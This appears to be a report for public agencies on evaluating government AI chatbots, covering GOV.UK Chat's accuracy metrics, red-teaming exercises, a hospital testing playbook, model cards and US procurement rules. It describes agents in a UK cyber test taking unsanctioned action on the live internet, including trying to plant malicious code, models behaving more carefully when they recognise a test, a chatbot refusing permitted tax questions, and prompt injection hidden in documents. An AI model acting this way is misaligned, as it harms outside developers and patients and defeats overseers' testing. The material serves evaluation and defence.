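GDS's satisfaction figures were almost the same in 2023, when it judged the answers not accurate enough, and in 2025, when accuracy had reached 90%. The surveys were too small to rule out a real change. In the app survey, 64% means 29 of 45 people, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the two groups of users differed. Even so, the satisfaction figures alone could not have shown which version was fit for release.

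People ask a chatbot about tax because they do not know the answer, so they will find it hard to notice a wrong one. They may even prefer the wrong answer. A restaurant owner may be pleased to be told, incorrectly, that he can keep some of the tips, while a claimant may give the chatbot a low score for correctly telling her that she does not qualify. Satisfaction also depends on things unrelated to accuracy. In one of GDS's studies, it rose when the team simulated faster answers.

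### How experts and programs marked the answers

The Government Digital Service's *We're running a private beta of GOV.UK Chat* (2024) reports that, for the business pilot, HMRC specialists scored answers for accuracy and GDS compared the chatbot's answers with examples written by its content designers, who write GOV.UK's guidance. The markers rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content, and many of the "inaccurate" answers dealt with only part of the question, so 90% is a stricter figure than it sounds. An answer without a useful link and an answer that invents a tax exemption could also each count as one failure, so an agency should record how serious each error is.

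Experts cannot mark every answer each time an engineer changes the software, so GDS also uses language models as graders. Two of their measures are factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are correct, and factual recall, the share of the necessary facts that the answer contains. For example, when the consumer organisation Which? asked about tax on rent, the chatbot correctly explained that landlords pay income tax on rent and that the first £1,000 is tax-free, and it gave two reporting limits and the registration deadline. It left out that landlords must choose between the £1,000 allowance and deducting their expenses, that mortgage interest is not a simple deduction, and that new digital reporting rules had begun. If the reference answer consists of these eight facts, precision is five out of five, or 100%, and recall is five out of eight, or 63%. Neither figure shows which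 of the missing facts could cost a landlord money.

Another automated measure is faithfulness, or whether the answer keeps to its sources. *Add faithfulness metric* (chaecramb, 2025), a proposed change to the chatbot's code that GDS adopted in January 2026, describes how the grader lists the facts in the retrieved passages and the claims in the answer, then judges each claim against the facts. *Building an Impact Assessment Assistant part 3* (myndrws, 2025) describes how a developer used the same measure on a chatbot built to help with impact assessments, to see whether it was relying on the documents or "freelancing with general knowledge".

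An answer can score high for faithfulness and still be wrong, because the grader checks it only against the passages that the search found. If the search finds a rule but misses the page with its exception, an answer that states the rule without the exception counts as faithful. Graders need reference answers to judge correctness, and these go out of date when the law changes. Measures of how similar two texts are in meaning take little compute, but they can rate "you must pay" and "you need not pay" as very similar.

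The grader can also make mistakes, and if it comes from the same family as the model that wrote the answer, both may make the same one. Claude writes the answers, and GDS's tools include graders from Amazon and OpenAI, which should reduce this risk. However, GDS does not report in its accounts of the pilots how often the graders agreed with the experts. An agency needs that comparison before it relies on automated scores, and can use it to correct them.

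### Attempts to break the chatbot

Before the public pilots, GDS also had colleagues from across government red-team the chatbot, with help from specialists in the government's AI Security Institute and its Incubator for Artificial Intelligence. GDS acknowledged in *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that this internal testing had sometimes produced inappropriate output, and it strengthened its filters in response.

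During the two later pilots, users tried 508 times to trick the chatbot into giving inappropriate or harmful answers, and GDS reports that its safeguards stopped every attempt. This is encouraging, but the count includes only attempts GDS noticed, and most pilot users were probably less skilled than a determined attacker. GDS still lists such manipulation as a risk. For a chatbot that cannot open anyone's file or make a payment, though, wrong answers to honest questions are the more common danger.

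### What an evaluation profile should measure

Outsiders found wrong answers of this kind within weeks of the launch. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes the group's own test. The chatbot gave a comprehensive and useful answer on whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. But when the group asked about giving a house to a sister, it answered that no capital gains tax would arise. The law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax. The group thought that accuracy on tax was below 90%, but noted that its sample was much smaller than GDS's. An average across all topics can hide a weak one, so an agency should report correctness by topic. It should also check answers against the law in force on the day of the test, since a source page may be incomplete or out of date.

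The profile needs a separate score for completeness, and markers should look closely at the first sentence of each answer. The tax group, posing as a pensioner with a £33,000 pension, asked whether the "heating payment" had to be paid back. The chatbot began with a confident no. Repayment depends on whether total taxable income exceeds £35,000, so someone with other income might have to repay. The answer later suggested checking the threshold, but a user in a hurry may have stopped reading by then.

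A chatbot can also give a correct yes or no for a wrong reason. The Times reported a question about tax-free childcare for a parent earning £99,000 who was due a £1,000 rise. Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation* reports that the chatbot said the parent would remain eligible because no upper income limit affected them at that level. In fact, the scheme excludes anyone who expects an adjusted net income above £100,000. This parent might stay just within the limit, but a little bank interest could end their eligibility. Dan Neidle, the tax expert who raised the case, called the chatbot's tax answers misleading. The responsible department told National Technology News, in *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*, that the chatbot had responded appropriately. Two markers could disagree in the same way, so the profile should specify beforehand whether a right conclusion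 with a wrong reason passes.

Faithfulness belongs in the profile mainly because it helps locate the cause of wrong answers. If an answer is wrong but faithful to the retrieved passages, the fault lies in the search or in the guidance, and a better language model may not help.

Refusals need two measures, because a chatbot can refuse too little or too much. GOV.UK Chat is supposed to decline requests for personal advice. Which? asked it how to reduce inheritance tax on an estate and could not get an answer even after rephrasing, though explaining the published exemptions might have been enough. An agency should report refusals beside accuracy, since declining hard questions can raise a chatbot's accuracy. If GDS's 90% accuracy figure covers only the questions the chatbot answered, a user with a question within scope had about a 79% chance of getting an accurate answer (0.88 × 0.90).

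Results broken down by language and reading level would show which users get worse answers. According to Which?, GOV.UK Chat offers no translation because the government cannot yet guarantee that translated answers would be accurate. This is cautious, but it leaves out people who struggle with English and may need the help most. Users also write in their own words, such as "heating payment" for the winter fuel payment. The agency can ask each test question in official terms, in everyday words, with spelling mistakes and in each language it supports, then compare the scores. Asking the same question several times would reveal any inconsistency like that which journalists found in MyCity.

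### Whether users act on wrong answers

A wrong answer does less harm if the user checks it, and both governments asked users to do so. In the 2023 pilot, however, the Government Digital Service (GDS) found that some users dismissed the risk of errors because they trusted GOV.UK. GDS now shows new users three introductory screens, one of which tells them that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check the sources, according to its *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). GDS reports that users appreciate the links under each answer, but this doesn't show that they open them. The government's publicity may also weaken the warning, because it promised business owners "instant, reliable answers" in *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*.

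An agency can measure how people act on wrong answers by giving volunteers a realistic task, showing some of them an answer it knows to be wrong, and counting how many finish the task with the wrong belief. GDS ran 99 usability tests with timed tasks in its business pilot and could adapt that method. If, for example, 10% of answers are wrong and 70% of users act without checking, about 7 in every 100 users act on a wrong answer. A better warning that cut the 70% to 50% would reduce this to 5, while halving the errors would reduce it to 3.5. New York relied on its warning without showing that it changed anyone's behaviour.

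Disclaimers may protect the agency more than the user. Which? explains that wrong advice may bind HMRC only if the taxpayer could reasonably rely on it and enforcing the law would be unfair enough to amount to an abuse of power. Which? thinks a taxpayer is unlikely to overturn a penalty by blaming the chatbot's answer, because the chatbot repeatedly tells people to check the official guidance. The person who gave the house to a sister would still owe the tax and perhaps a fine.

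## Red-teaming medical chatbots for the US military

When the US Defense Department tested chatbots for military medicine in autumn 2024, it wanted testers who could recognise a dangerous medical answer. More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the armed services, the Defense Health Agency and the military's medical university. The British government drew GOV.UK Chat's red-teamers from its own departments and security specialists.

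The Department of Defense's AI office, CDAO, sponsored the exercise, and Humane Intelligence, an American nonprofit that organises tests of AI systems, ran it. According to the department's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine* (2025), the testers tried three popular language models on two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. A summary can leave out an allergy that the notes mention, and a clinician who reads only the summary has no sign that anything is missing. An advice chatbot may have only the information the user has typed, and could reassure someone who needs urgent care.

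A department spokesperson described the sessions in DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025). The organisers invited clinicians and analysts who had expressed interest and told them to act out realistic situations with fictional patients. They kept the testers anonymous and hid the models' names so that opinions about a company would not affect the testing. Internal and external reviewers checked the plan beforehand.

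The spokesperson said the design minimised selection bias, but people who volunteer to test a chatbot probably differ from those who use one because their hospital bought it. Fictional cases protect patients' privacy, but they tend to be tidier than real notes, which are full of abbreviations, copied passages and contradictions. A hospital would have to test the tool on real notes, inside its own secure systems, before relying on it.

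The testers produced more than 800 findings of "potential vulnerabilities and biases", or about four each. The spokesperson said that some concerned demographic bias and gave few other details. The department's announcement does not break the findings down by model, use or severity, or explain who judged them. A hospital therefore can't tell whether they include serious errors, such as missing an allergy, or are mostly clumsy phrasing. Hiding the models' names from testers was sensible, but the department also withheld them afterwards, so other agencies can't apply the results to the models they are considering.

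The exercise was exploratory, and no approval decision was pending for either use. The findings are expected to shape the department's policies, according to the Military Health System's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025). CDAO also planned to use them to build benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors, and to write a playbook so that other parts of the department could run their own exercises.

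### How Singapore judged its findings

Humane Intelligence ran a similar exercise with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) in November and December 2024, and IMDA published far more about the method. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how people from nine Asian countries tested four language models for cultural bias. In Singapore, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology took part in person, and 308 people later joined online.

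Before testing, the experts gave examples of bias from their own countries and voted on which categories mattered most. The Indian group ranked caste first. An American benchmark that IMDA used to start the discussion has no category for caste, so a team that adopted its list unchanged would have missed the Indian group's main concern.

IMDA told the testers to behave like ordinary users, not attackers. One tester asked the model for a conversation between three prisoners in Singapore, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use. The model gave them Chinese, Indian and Malay names respectively, which matched local stereotypes about each group.

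Testers flagged responses they thought were biased and wrote down why. Annotators who knew the language then accepted or rejected each flag, after half a day of training that covered borderline cases. They still had to make debatable judgements. In one accepted case, a Vietnamese user asked why her director might think a woman unsuitable for promotion. The model listed social prejudice and a shortage of role models. The tester flagged this as justifying the prejudice, but someone else could read it as a fair explanation.

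In the in-person exercise, annotators accepted 1,335 of 2,209 flagged responses (60%). If Humane Intelligence had not already reviewed the 800 military findings in a similar way, such a review could have removed many of them.

The scoring also affected what testers found. IMDA wanted short examples for a future benchmark, so a tester earned three points for a failure after one prompt, two points after two prompts and one point after three. One prompt was enough for 86% of the accepted findings. IMDA takes this as evidence that bias is easy to elicit, but its testers had a strong incentive to look for failures that took only one prompt. They had little chance of finding harms that develop over a long conversation, such as a medical chatbot gradually agreeing with a patient's mistaken diagnosis.

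### Three kinds of testing in NIST's ARIA pilot

NIST's ARIA pilot combined red-teaming with model testing and field testing. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, report that five organisations submitted seven applications. In model testing, NIST gave each application a fixed set of prompts. In red-teaming, people tried to break the application's rules, and in field testing they used it for ordinary tasks. According to NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024), model testing confirms claimed capabilities, red-teaming stress-tests the application, and field testing shows how people use it.

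NIST used harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones. Red-teamers tried to make a television guide reveal plot twists, which stood in for private information. They also tried to make a meal planner ignore dietary restrictions and a travel planner invent places. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) reports that any adult living in the United States could join the red team, and 457 people enrolled. This approach brought in a wide range of people at little risk, but success at extracting a plot twist may not predict success at extracting a medical record.

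NIST (2025) published example risk scores for three of the applications. The scores run from 0 to 10, and higher is worse.

| | Travel planner | Television guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red-teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

Each application scored worst under a different method. Red-teaming alone would have made the meal planner look much safer than the fixed prompts did, and would not have shown the television guide's poorer results with ordinary users. The scores are rough because the fixed tests used three prompts for the television guide and eight for the meal planner. NIST warns against comparing the columns, which cover different applications and tasks, and *Branching Out* (2025) adds that the pilot's results do not yet account for measurement uncertainty.

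NIST counted an application as breaking its rules if it released forbidden content or withheld permitted content. The second part of that definition would also cover a medical chatbot that refuses too many questions. In September 2026, NIST followed the pilot with a manual for planning such evaluations.

### Why a count of findings is not a failure rate

Suppose testers try 100 attacks on one model and 20 succeed, then try 400 on another and 40 succeed. The second model has twice as many findings but half the success rate. ARIA's questionnaire asked each red-teamer how many attacks they had tried and how many had worked, which gives both the number of findings and the success rate. The Defense Department announced only the number of findings.

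Even the success rate of attacks does not show how often a system fails in normal use, because testers choose their attacks. Consider an invented summariser used for patients with allergies. It omits the allergy from 30% of summaries when the notes mention it only in a long paragraph of free text, and from 0.1% otherwise. If 2% of patients have notes of the first type, the overall failure rate is

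(0.02 × 0.30) + (0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%.

Testers who find the weakness and focus on it will see a failure rate of 30%, while those who never think of it will see almost no failures. The hospital could not use either group's figure to work out that it should expect about 70 omitted allergies in the next 10,000 summaries.

IMDA makes this mistake in its report when it writes that 55.6% of all English prompts about race, religion and ethnicity led to a biased response. The figure is 115 accepted findings out of 207 flagged responses. It leaves out prompts whose responses nobody flagged, so the share of all prompts was probably lower.

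IMDA also reports that annotators accepted 67% of flagged responses in regional languages and 49% in English, and suggests that safeguards are weaker outside English. That may be true, but each country had its own annotator for the regional language, while IMDA-affiliated staff judged the English responses, so some of the gap may come from stricter judging of the English responses. IMDA calls the results indicative and notes that testers' language skills influenced them.

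To estimate a failure rate, the hospital needs a random sample of ordinary cases. If it checks 300 randomly chosen summaries for patients with allergies and finds no omitted allergies, it can be about 95% confident that the true omission rate is below 1%. At a rate of 1%, the chance of 300 correct summaries in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The same reasoning does not apply to 300 unsuccessful attacks, because they are not a random sample of the situations in which the system will be used.

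Red-teaming is more useful for discovering what to measure than for measuring it. Microsoft's guidance for product teams recommends manual red-teaming first to identify harms, then systematic measurement. The Defense Department's plan to turn findings into benchmarks follows the same order. But these benchmarks will omit any harms the testers missed, and a vendor that has seen the questions can train its model to pass. The department would need to keep some questions secret and replace them regularly.

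### What a red-team playbook specifies

An official learns very little from a supplier's statement that it has "red-teamed" its product. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) found no agreement on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red-teaming, and warned that using it as an answer to every safety concern "verges on security theater". The agency therefore has to define the term itself.

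UNESCO's *Red Teaming Artificial Intelligence for Social Good* (2025) is a playbook for a wider audience. Global Teacher Prize's *New UNESCO Playbook Helps Communities Red Team AI for Social Good* lists policymakers, educators and civil society groups among the intended readers. UNESCO developed the playbook with Humane Intelligence from an exercise on how generative AI can enable abuse of women and girls, and it presents red-teaming as an accessible way to expose stereotypes, bias and other harms. A hospital could use this approach to involve patients and find harms its engineers had not considered. But the hospital's own playbook also needs rules for judging severity, blocking release and checking repairs, because it has to help an official approve or refuse a particular system. The rest of this example follows a hospital preparing to test a note summariser.

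The playbook first identifies the system under test, including the model version, instructions, filters, document sources and user accounts. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) criticises current practice for focusing on individual models and overlooking their interactions with users and surroundings. The hospital should include in the test the record system that supplies the notes and the screen that displays the summary, because a clinician may miss a correct warning at the bottom of a long page. It can also request the vendor's own red-team results.

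Next, the hospital lists who might cause harm, such as an outsider trying to obtain records or an employee looking up a colleague's diagnosis. The list also includes people who might make honest mistakes, such as a tired doctor who pastes in notes from two patients or a nurse who uses an abbreviation that means different things in different departments. ARIA's red-teamers acted as attackers, and Singapore's acted as ordinary users. The hospital should schedule both types of session.

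Frontline staff and patients should help write the scenarios. Clinicians know which omissions are dangerous, while a patient may know how an old, mistaken diagnosis keeps reappearing in their records. Each scenario sets out the starting situation, the tester's role and what counts as a failure. *Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* describes an earlier medical exercise in which organisers supplied ready-made clinical notes so that testers could ask complex questions quickly, but also let them invent their own cases.

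That exercise put at least one clinician and one computer scientist at every table. The clinicians contributed realistic and ethically difficult situations, and the technical testers knew more ways to push a model past its limits. The hospital should add patients and some staff who have never seen the tool, and it needs to record who employs the testers. NORC's *THIA Red-Teaming Summary* (2026), about a health assistant for people caring for older relatives, defines red-teaming as work by "independent evaluators", but all five testers were NORC staff. NORC discloses this, so readers can take it into account.

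How testers are paid also affects the results. CDAO offered a bounty in an earlier exercise in spring 2024. A bounty for each finding can attract skilled attackers, but it also rewards people for submitting many versions of the same flaw. Paying testers for their time avoids this and makes it easier for patients on low incomes to take part. The hospital could add a bonus for finding a new type of serious failure.

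A severity scale then prevents a long list of trivial findings from hiding a dangerous one. The hospital might use this invented scale.

| Severity | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The summary omits a life-threatening allergy | Release stops until a fix passes retesting |
| High | The summary includes another patient's diagnosis | Release stops until a fix passes retesting |
| Medium | The summary puts two appointments in the wrong order | The hospital fixes it by an agreed date |
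| Low | The summary repeats a sentence | The team records it for a later update |

Severity measures how much harm a failure would cause, and the hospital should record separately how easily testers can reproduce the failure. If only the most easily reproduced failures counted as critical, a rare omission that could kill someone might rank near the bottom of the list.

The rules on data and containment cover which records testers may use, who may read the results and what the system can reach. Testers should work with fictional or properly anonymised patients, on a copy of the system that cannot contact real patients. A playbook needs containment rules before testing starts because an AI agent may act outside the test environment. During a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. Schneier (2026),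 in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quotes the institute's count of 10 runs out of 122 in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute found no real-world harm and is adding real-time monitoring and finer network controls.

The log should cover every attempt, including failed ones, since the hospital can't calculate a success rate without them. Each entry should include the conversation, the documents the system used, the software version and the judge's decision. At least two people should judge each serious finding separately, with a third to settle disagreements. Judges also need an "unclear" option. Across ARIA's 964 risk annotations, annotators recorded 111 times that they could not determine whether an application had broken its rules.

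A stopping rule prevents the team from ending the exercise as soon as the results look good. For example, the hospital could require testers to complete every scenario and then continue until two consecutive sessions reveal no new type of critical or high-severity failure. Testers may have run out of ideas by then, so the last session should include new people. A separate rule should require testers to stop at once if the system reaches a real patient or record.

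After a fix, the team repeats the original test and tries variations written by someone who did not make the fix. It also reruns ordinary cases, because the fix may have broken them. For example, an engineer could stop the summariser from mixing up patients by making it reject any note that contains two names, but it would then also reject notes that name the patient's doctor. The playbook should state which earlier tests the team must repeat if the fix changes the model or its instructions.

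Finally, the playbook lists who receives the report. The official who will sign for the system should get every unresolved critical and high-severity finding directly, rather than through the project team's summary. Engineers need enough detail to reproduce the failures. The public version can leave out instructions that would help an attacker, but it should still give the system version, the types of tester, the number of attempts, the findings by severity and what the hospital fixed. The Defense Department published much less than this. IMDA's report shows that an agency can release many examples and its scoring rules without naming the testers.

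### Testing systems that can act

A summariser that only displays text can mislead a clinician, but one that is also allowed to send messages and change records can cause harm before anyone reads its output. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reflects a similar shift in concern, as its follow-up exercise tested applications for data leaks instead of models for stereotypes. More than 80 participants from 14 Asian countries took part.

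The hospital should first list every action the system can take and the account it uses for each. Testers then ask for actions outside the user's authority, such as opening the file of a patient on another ward. The record system itself should reject these actions even if the model attempts them, because a reworded request may get past the model's refusal. For allowed actions, testers check whether a person has to approve them and whether the approval screen shows exactly what will change and for whom.

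Hostile text in incoming documents needs separate tests. A language model receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text, and it may not reliably tell them apart. Someone could hide an instruction to the system in a referral letter, perhaps in print too faint for a clinician to notice. When the clinician asks for a summary, the system also tries to carry out the hidden instruction. A filter that checks only users' questions will miss the attack because the clinician's question is harmless.

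Testers can place harmless instructions in fictional letters, attachments and web pages, and see whether the system follows them. They should check the message queue and the records as well as the system's reply, because the system may send a message without mentioning it. The most dangerous combination of abilities is reading documents from outside, opening confidential files and sending messages, because it lets an attacker extract a patient's record by putting instructions in a letter. Removing any one of these abilities blocks that route, and is more dependable than telling the model to ignore suspicious text.

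### When a model recognises a test

Some language models have written in their reasoning, before answering, that a task looked like a test. If a model behaves more carefully when it detects a test, the hospital will see fewer failures in testing than in use. This can happen without any intention to deceive, since the model may have learned from many exam-style cases in its training that such cases call for cautious answers.

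Fictional patients could make the problem worse. An invented case with a textbook history and one tidy question looks more like a medical exam question than a record from a busy clinic. Testers can copy the length, layout and mistakes of real notes, and keep words such as "test" out of file names and accounts. They should also run the system with the instructions and tools it will have in service.

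The hospital can check whether presentation matters by giving the summariser the same clinical facts in two forms, an exam question and a realistic record. Suppose it omits the allergy in 2 of 200 exam-style cases and 12 of 200 realistic ones. The model may behave differently when it detects an exam, or messy notes may be harder to summarise. Either way, the hospital should base its decision on the realistic cases.

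Reading the model's reasoning may help show whether it recognised a test, but a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. A stronger check is to run the summariser on real notes for a few weeks without showing clinicians the results, while reviewers compare a random sample of the summaries with the full records. If the summariser fails much more often on these notes than it did in testing, the hospital should not approve it on the basis of the test results.

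## Model cards, the US purchasing rule and the UK's public record

A hospital can test a summariser itself, but only the supplier knows how it trained the model and what went wrong in its own tests. The supplier is supposed to share that information in a model card. The US government now requires its agencies to ask for one when they buy a language model, and the British government requires departments to publish a similar record of the tools they use.

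Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they presented at a conference on fairness in January 2019. Researchers had discovered, only after commercial face recognition programs were in use, that the programs made more errors on darker-skinned women. The makers' documentation, if they supplied any, contained little warning for buyers. Mitchell and her co-authors, nearly all at Google, wanted every released model to come with a one- or two-page record in nine sections.

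| Section | Contents |
|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type of model, licence, contact |
| Intended use | The uses and users the developer had in mind, and uses that are out of scope |
| Factors | Groups of people, equipment and conditions that may affect how well the model works |
| Metrics | The measures, the reasons for choosing them, and any score cut-offs |
| Evaluation data | The test data, and why the developer chose it |
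| Training data | The same details or, if they are confidential, at least the mix of groups |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations of factors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms and steps taken against them |
| Caveats and recommendations | Groups missing from the tests, and further testing needed |

The list of out-of-scope uses may be the most valuable entry for a buyer. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) describes these as uses that people could easily confuse with the intended ones. One of the two example cards in the original proposal covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. It lists emotion detection as an unsuitable use, because the people who labelled the training photographs judged only whether a face looked like it was smiling. An agency that read the card would learn that the program doesn't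 measure how contented its visitors are.

### Results for each group

The proposal's central demand is that developers break down their results by group and by combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues explain the need for combinations with the case of Emma DeGraffenreid, who took part in a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. She argued that the company discriminated against Black women. The judges answered that it hired many women and many Black people. But the women were white secretaries, and the Black employees were men who worked in its factories.

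The same thing can happen in a table of test results. Suppose an agency buys a program that checks claimants' identity photographs, and tests it on 2,000 genuine claimants. The invented figures below show how many the program wrongly rejects.

| | Under 60 | 60 and over | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 90 of 500 (18%) | 10 of 500 (2%) | 10% |
| Men | 10 of 500 (2%) | 90 of 500 (18%) | 10% |
| All | 10% | 10% | 10% |

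A card that reported results separately by sex and by age would show a 10% rejection rate for every group. It would have to combine sex and age to show that the program rejects younger women and older men nine times as often as everyone else.

But the number of combinations grows quickly. Six characteristics with four categories each give 24 groups, and reporting every pair of categories from different characteristics adds 240 more. If 2,400 people were tested and spread evenly, each pair would contain about 150 of them, and a measured error rate of 10% would have a margin of error of plus or minus 5 percentage points or so. With 240 comparisons at the usual 5% significance level, about 12 would suggest unequal treatment by chance even if the program's error rate were the same for every group. This is why the proposal calls for confidence intervals, and why an agency should decide before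 testing which combinations matter most for its service.

The developer also needs to know which group each person belongs to. In the smile detector's test data, annotators had guessed people's sex and age from photographs, and there were no labels for race or skin type. The card therefore could not report results by skin type, a known source of errors, and it listed this gap among its caveats. It did show that when the program labelled someone as smiling, it was wrong much more often for older men than for other groups.

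The second example covers Perspective, a tool from Google's sister company Jigsaw that scores how "toxic" an online comment is. The testers put different identity terms into the same template sentences and compared the scores. The first version performed badly on sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the fifth performed much better. The developer therefore has to write a new card for each release.

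Mitchell and colleagues recommended outside audits and adversarial testing as well as model cards, because a card is only as reliable as the people who write it. They thought it unlikely that anyone could soon standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones.

### From two pages to 120

Developers of large language models now publish system cards that are much longer than originally proposed. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4 had about 60 pages, and Anthropic's 2025 card for Claude 4 had about 120. Much of the extra length covers dangers that worry developers and governments, such as whether a model could help someone build a weapon or deceive its overseers. The Claude 4 card doesn't include how often the model misstates a benefit rule, but a welfare official might still find parts of it useful, such as the results on how easily hostile text in a document can take control of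 the model.

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang et al., 2024) analysed 32,111 model cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. About three quarters described how the developer trained the model, but fewer than one in five had a completed section on evaluation, and the same was true of limitations. An earlier paper, *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation*, found a substantial gap between the original proposal for model cards and the cards developers were publishing. Many models on Hugging Face are hobby or research projects that no agency would buy, so commercial suppliers' cards may be fuller. But buyers need the information that developers most often leave out. An agency should ask the supplier about any blank section, and should not assume that a blank limitations section means the model has none.

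### What US agencies must ask for

In December 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum known as M-26-04. It applies to every language model that a federal agency buys, whatever the intended use. It does not apply to national security systems or to models that agencies obtain under a free open-source licence, though agencies should look into those models before using them. In every solicitation for a language model, the agency must request four things.

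| Item | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | The developer's statement of appropriate and inappropriate uses |
| Model, system or data card | Often a summary of training, known risks, mitigations and benchmark scores |
| Resources for users | Tutorials, developer guides or similar help |
| A way to give feedback | An inbox or contact for reporting outputs that breach the government's principles |

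OMB describes what a model card often includes, but it sets no minimum contents and does not ask for results by group. A supplier could answer the request with a half-empty card like those Liang and colleagues found.

An agency that wants more can ask for "enhanced" information. This includes:

- the system prompts, which are the standing instructions that tell the model how to answer
- the kinds of output that filters block, and the supplier's use of red-teaming
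- any training outside the United States, and any changes made to comply with foreign regulations
- the results and methods of the supplier's bias evaluations, and benchmark scores for accuracy or honesty on both clear and ambiguous questions
- tools for controlling the model, such as settings that make it cite its sources
- changes by a vendor that did not develop the model, such as its own filters, instructions or further training.

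The last item matters because agencies often buy through a reseller or get the model inside a larger product. A reseller can pass on only what the developer is willing to share. OMB tells agencies to take this into account, but not what to do if the developer refuses. The vendor can at least describe its own changes.

Agencies should also avoid, where practicable, making vendors disclose sensitive technical data such as model weights, the numbers that training produces. An approving official loses very little from this limit, because nobody can tell by looking at the weights whether a model will answer questions about housing benefit correctly. A list of the questions it got wrong in testing would be a real help.

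If a vendor breaches the requirements and refuses to correct the problem, the agency should be able to end the contract. OMB therefore tells agencies to state in the contract that the relevant requirements are material to eligibility and payment. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Unless OMB's director decides otherwise, the memorandum expires on 11 December 2027, before many contracts signed under it end.

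### The dispute over "unbiased AI"

OMB's purpose for this paperwork is narrower than that of the 2019 proposal. Agencies are to use the documents to check that a model complies with the two "Unbiased AI Principles" in *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order of July 2025. "Truth-seeking" means that the model answers factual questions truthfully, prioritises historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledges uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it does not manipulate its answers in favour of ideological dogmas. Developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into its outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

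The administration argues that a government should not pay for tools that sacrifice accuracy to a political agenda. The executive order gives the example of an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including popes and America's founders. It says the government should hesitate to regulate what companies sell to the public, but it distinguishes this from deciding what the government itself buys. The distinction is reasonable, and most of the first principle is uncontroversial. New York's chatbot would have been better if it had acknowledged uncertainty instead of telling tenants that they could never withhold rent.

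The second principle is much harder to apply. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, called the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually", according to Will's *‘Hallelujah’* (2026). Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. She worries that officials could use the phrase to exclude a supplier whose model gives answers they dislike. BSA, the software industry's trade association, called the principles infeasible in *Business Software Alliance Comments on the General Services Administration’s Request for Comment* (2026).

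OMB suggests testing neutrality with prompt pairs, which are two versions of a question that differ only in their political subject. A tester could ask for summaries of 100 bills, naming a Republican sponsor in one version and a Democratic sponsor in the other, and count how often the tone changes. This would show whether the model treats the two parties consistently, but not what a neutral answer is when the parties disagree about a fact. In those cases the two principles can conflict, because a truthful answer will favour one side.

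For most public services, though, political balance is not the main concern. OMB observes that neutrality will probably matter less than truthfulness for a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. A benefits assistant could pass every prompt-pair test and still give worse answers to people who write in broken English, and the memorandum does not require the agency to check for this. A separate memorandum, M-25-21, requires federal agencies to test high-impact AI before use.

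### How the Energy Department applies the rule

An agency can add requirements that OMB leaves out. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to its contracting officers dated 8 May, makes the request for documents one step in a longer process. Before inviting bids, the office that wants the AI must complete an impact assessment covering civil rights, privacy, data quality and human oversight. A high-impact system needs written agreement from the department's chief AI officer before the contract is awarded, along with legal review and cybersecurity approval. Solicitations should specify the intended use and minimum accuracy, and the system must pass validation testing before use.

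The attached contract clause also requires contractors to test for demographic as well as ideological bias, which brings back some of what Mitchell and colleagues wanted. Contractors must document known failures, check every year that the system still complies, and give advance written notice of changes likely to affect its accuracy, neutrality or safety. If a contractor breaches the clause, the department first sends a notice and allows time to correct the breach. It can then withhold payment, suspend parts of the system or terminate the contract.

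Two features weaken this. The clause calls for bias tests on "Contractor provided, government approved Government-defined test suites", which leaves it unclear who writes the questions. If the contractor writes them, it can choose ones that its model answers well. The department also provides for many of the results, including those on bias, only "upon request", so an official who never asks for them won't receive them, despite having a contractual right to them.

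The letter also leaves out management and operating contracts, under which companies and universities run the department's national laboratories. The department found it too complicated to apply the policy to research and promised further guidance.

### GSA's contract clause

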